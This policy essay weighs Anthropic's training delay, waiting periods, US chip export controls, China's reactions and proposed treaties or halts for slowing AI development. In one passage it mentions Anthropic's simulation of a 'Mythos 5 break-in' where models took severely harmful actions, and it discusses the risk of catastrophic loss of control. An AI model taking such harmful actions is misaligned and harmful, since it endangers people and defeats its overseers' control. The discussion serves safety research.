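A delay uses up the lead over China only if it postpones dangerous capabilities, and some delays hardly do. On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). The AI Futures Project treats the delay as six weeks long and, using its model, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

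The figure is only two or three days, about 6% of the nominal six-week delay, because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods and then start the run with better ones. Anthropic therefore gives up almost none of its lead over China, but it also gains almost no extra time for safety work.

Waiting periods do more because they apply again to each new model. Anthropic is trying one of 14 days. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The proposed 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. That forecast is very uncertain, and it generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small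 improvement to a model.

If Chinese companies kept their usual pace, the longer waiting period would reduce members' eight-month lead to about six months at the first milestone and three to four and a half months at the second. Members could therefore adopt it without China and stay ahead. Adding a year or two would eliminate their lead on the same assumption.

Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Amodei favours holding back models that cross a capability threshold until safety and security have improved to match. Someone would have to judge how much improvement is enough, and Lifland expects disputes over such judgements because the science of risk assessment is immature. A cap would probably be easier to check, and so better suited to a coalition whose members suspect one another of cheating. But it could also slow safety research if that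 work uses the same computers as other AI research.

### When a delay makes loss of control less likely

A delay can make AI systems safer if researchers use the time to develop methods that work and the developers of dangerous systems then adopt them. As an example with invented numbers, suppose members and outsiders each build one dangerous system, and each system has an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophic loss of control. Members delay theirs, hoping to find methods that would halve that chance.

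| Result of the delay | Total risk |
| --- | --- |
| No usable methods | 36% |
| Methods that only members adopt | 28% |
| Methods that both sides adopt | 19% |

The members can reach 19% only if they are still ahead when the delay ends. If an outsider overtakes them, it cannot use methods that have not been developed yet, so the best possible result is 28%. The result could be worse, because members who saw a rival ahead might abandon the delay and rush. If an outsider was going to build the first dangerous system anyway, the members' delay does not reduce the risk from that system unless it helps bring about an agreement.

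It is uncertain whether a year or two would produce good enough methods. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 break-in, newer models took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 did, which supports Amodei's belief that developers can learn from current systems. But those models are still far less reliable than a superintelligent system would need to be, and Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough, even with AI speeding up the research.

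Chinese developers have their own reasons to adopt safety methods that members publish, but whether they do may depend on how much computing power the methods need. Heath's figure for OpenAI's expanded monitoring is 20% more computing, which would be a serious sacrifice for a company that cannot buy enough chips, though only a nuisance for one with plenty. Chip controls could therefore protect the members' delay while making outsiders less willing to use the safety methods developed during it. Members could reduce this problem by concentrating on methods that need little computing power, or by supplying outsiders with some computing power for safety work under supervision.

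### The rule on remote access to chips

American export controls long barred Chinese companies from buying the best American chips but let them train models over the internet on chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026, two months after Amodei's essay asked for action on this, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict such remote training. The rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Data centres abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, and officials will review applications case by case, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026).

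The effect could be large. The Business Times reported in November that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). If the rule halved the pace of every Chinese company, the members in the first table could delay for 12 months and still keep a lead of at least eight months.

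That is close to the best case for members. The report relies on unnamed sources and concerns one company. The expectation also depends on a total loss of access, which case-by-case licensing may not cause. A longer gap between releases does not prove that progress slowed by the same amount, because each release could be a bigger step. The lead depends on the fastest Chinese developer, which might be a company with more chips at home.

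### Controls as a brake and as a bargaining tool

China's commerce ministry responded to the rule the next day. It said the United States stretches the concept of national security and abuses export controls to interfere in normal trade between China and other countries. The ministry asked Washington to settle the dispute through consultation and threatened countermeasures if it refused (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The ministry was objecting to trade restrictions, and did not say whether China would accept limits on AI development that applied equally to both countries.

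China's Foreign Ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that an editorial in the state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and argued that excluding China would make loss of control more likely. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, found it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to widen the lead over it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help on safety while restricting its computing power (ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026)).

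Amodei acknowledges that slowing AI worldwide will need China, and told CBS News that a refusal by China and other adversaries to slow down was the "toughest dilemma" of his plan. He wants to keep the controls because he thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. If he is right, a slowdown that lost the lead could leave everyone worse off, and the controls make it possible to slow down without losing it. But they then work by slowing China, which they do only while they remain in place. Beijing has little reason to bargain for their removal if Washington means to keep them.

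The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib would use economic pressure differently. Under their idea of trade throttling, the United States would use trade to pressure China into a mutual deal. Washington would have to be willing to end the pressure once China agreed, giving up the slowing effect of that pressure in exchange for verified limits on both sides.

Events in 2025 show that such pressure can produce a deal, but also that China can apply pressure of its own. China restricted exports of several rare earth metals in April, and some carmakers soon ran short of magnets. The United States restricted sales of chip design software to China in May, then lifted the restriction in July as part of a deal that eased the flow of rare earths. A promise to stop training large models is much harder to verify than that deal, which was easy to check because companies knew whether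 their magnets had arrived.

A coalition without China could make this kind of pressure stronger, since China would find it harder to replace one trading partner with another. Its members could also share the losses from Chinese retaliation. They would have to agree beforehand on what they wanted from Beijing and which restrictions they would lift in return. If some wanted a mutual slowdown and others wanted to keep China behind permanently, Chinese negotiators would have reason to doubt any offer.

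*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a conditional AI safety treaty with at least the United States and China as members. Developers could train models above a set amount of computing only under strict oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit the models and the companies' security and management, and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Both governments could promise this more easily than MIRI's halt, because one that doubts the danger could sign without giving up anything immediately. The difficulty would come later, when inspectors must agree that a particular model is too dangerous and a government must stop its leading company. If China had not signed, such a finding would stop members' companies but leave Chinese ones free to continue.

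Lifland wants the United States to act first by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. This would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and the two countries could then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. If the United States had an eight-month lead and the talks failed after four months, it would still be four months ahead. The pause would therefore risk only part of the lead, provided that the United States sets a deadline and China doesn't use the talks to catch up.

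Another post from the same group, *How to pace the US frontier*, accepts that starting with domestic rules may be good. Anthropic seemed more cautious in June, when it said that a slowdown or pause would need the leading laboratories to take part and a credible way to show that they had complied, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*. These views are compatible if the domestic rules are modest, such as a waiting period, and the larger delay begins only after an agreement.

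### Whether the institute's halt could work without China

A coalition of democracies could carry out part of MIRI's plan by itself. It includes the makers of the most advanced chips and of the machines that print them, so it could track new chips and refuse to sell them to China. It could also monitor data centres and ban dangerous research within its own borders. But it could not find the chips already in China, tell how Chinese companies use them, or stop Chinese researchers from improving their algorithms.

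A regime without China also could not keep China below the limit of 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek had passed that level by early 2025. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior American export-control official, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Assuming each chip performed 250 trillion useful operations a second, 2,000 of them, or 1%, would reach the limit in a little over three weeks.

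Supply matters much more for very large training runs. A run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy all 200,000 chips for nearly eight months, with none left for experiments or customers. Denying China foreign chips could therefore delay a system that needs that much computing. The delay would shrink as Huawei made more and better chips and as researchers learned to train the same system with fewer operations. Chinese researchers could still look for such methods even though members had forbidden their own researchers to do so.

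MIRI wants a halt that can last for decades, but denying China chips would have to be extraordinarily effective to sustain a halt for even one decade. Suppose that superintelligence is 12 months' work beyond today's best models and that China is eight months behind those models. China would need 20 months to reach superintelligence at its usual pace. To delay that for ten years, the coalition would have to slow China to a sixth of its usual pace for the whole decade. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Controls might lengthen that to a year or two.

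The plan's last resort would also be more dangerous without China. The United States and China together could probably stop a smaller country from building superintelligence without going to war. A coalition that tried to sabotage or bomb Chinese data centres would be attacking a nuclear power, and if the conflict escalated, it would be a different kind of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues do not propose such attacks, and they treat China's participation as essential.

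Members could still prepare for a halt that includes China. Monitors need reliable ways to tell whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one, without seeing a company's secrets. Engineers can develop these methods and test them on American, Dutch or Japanese computers before any treaty exists. The employees' letter asks for tools of this kind. If the methods worked, negotiators could offer Beijing a tested system and let Chinese inspectors use it on American data centres first.
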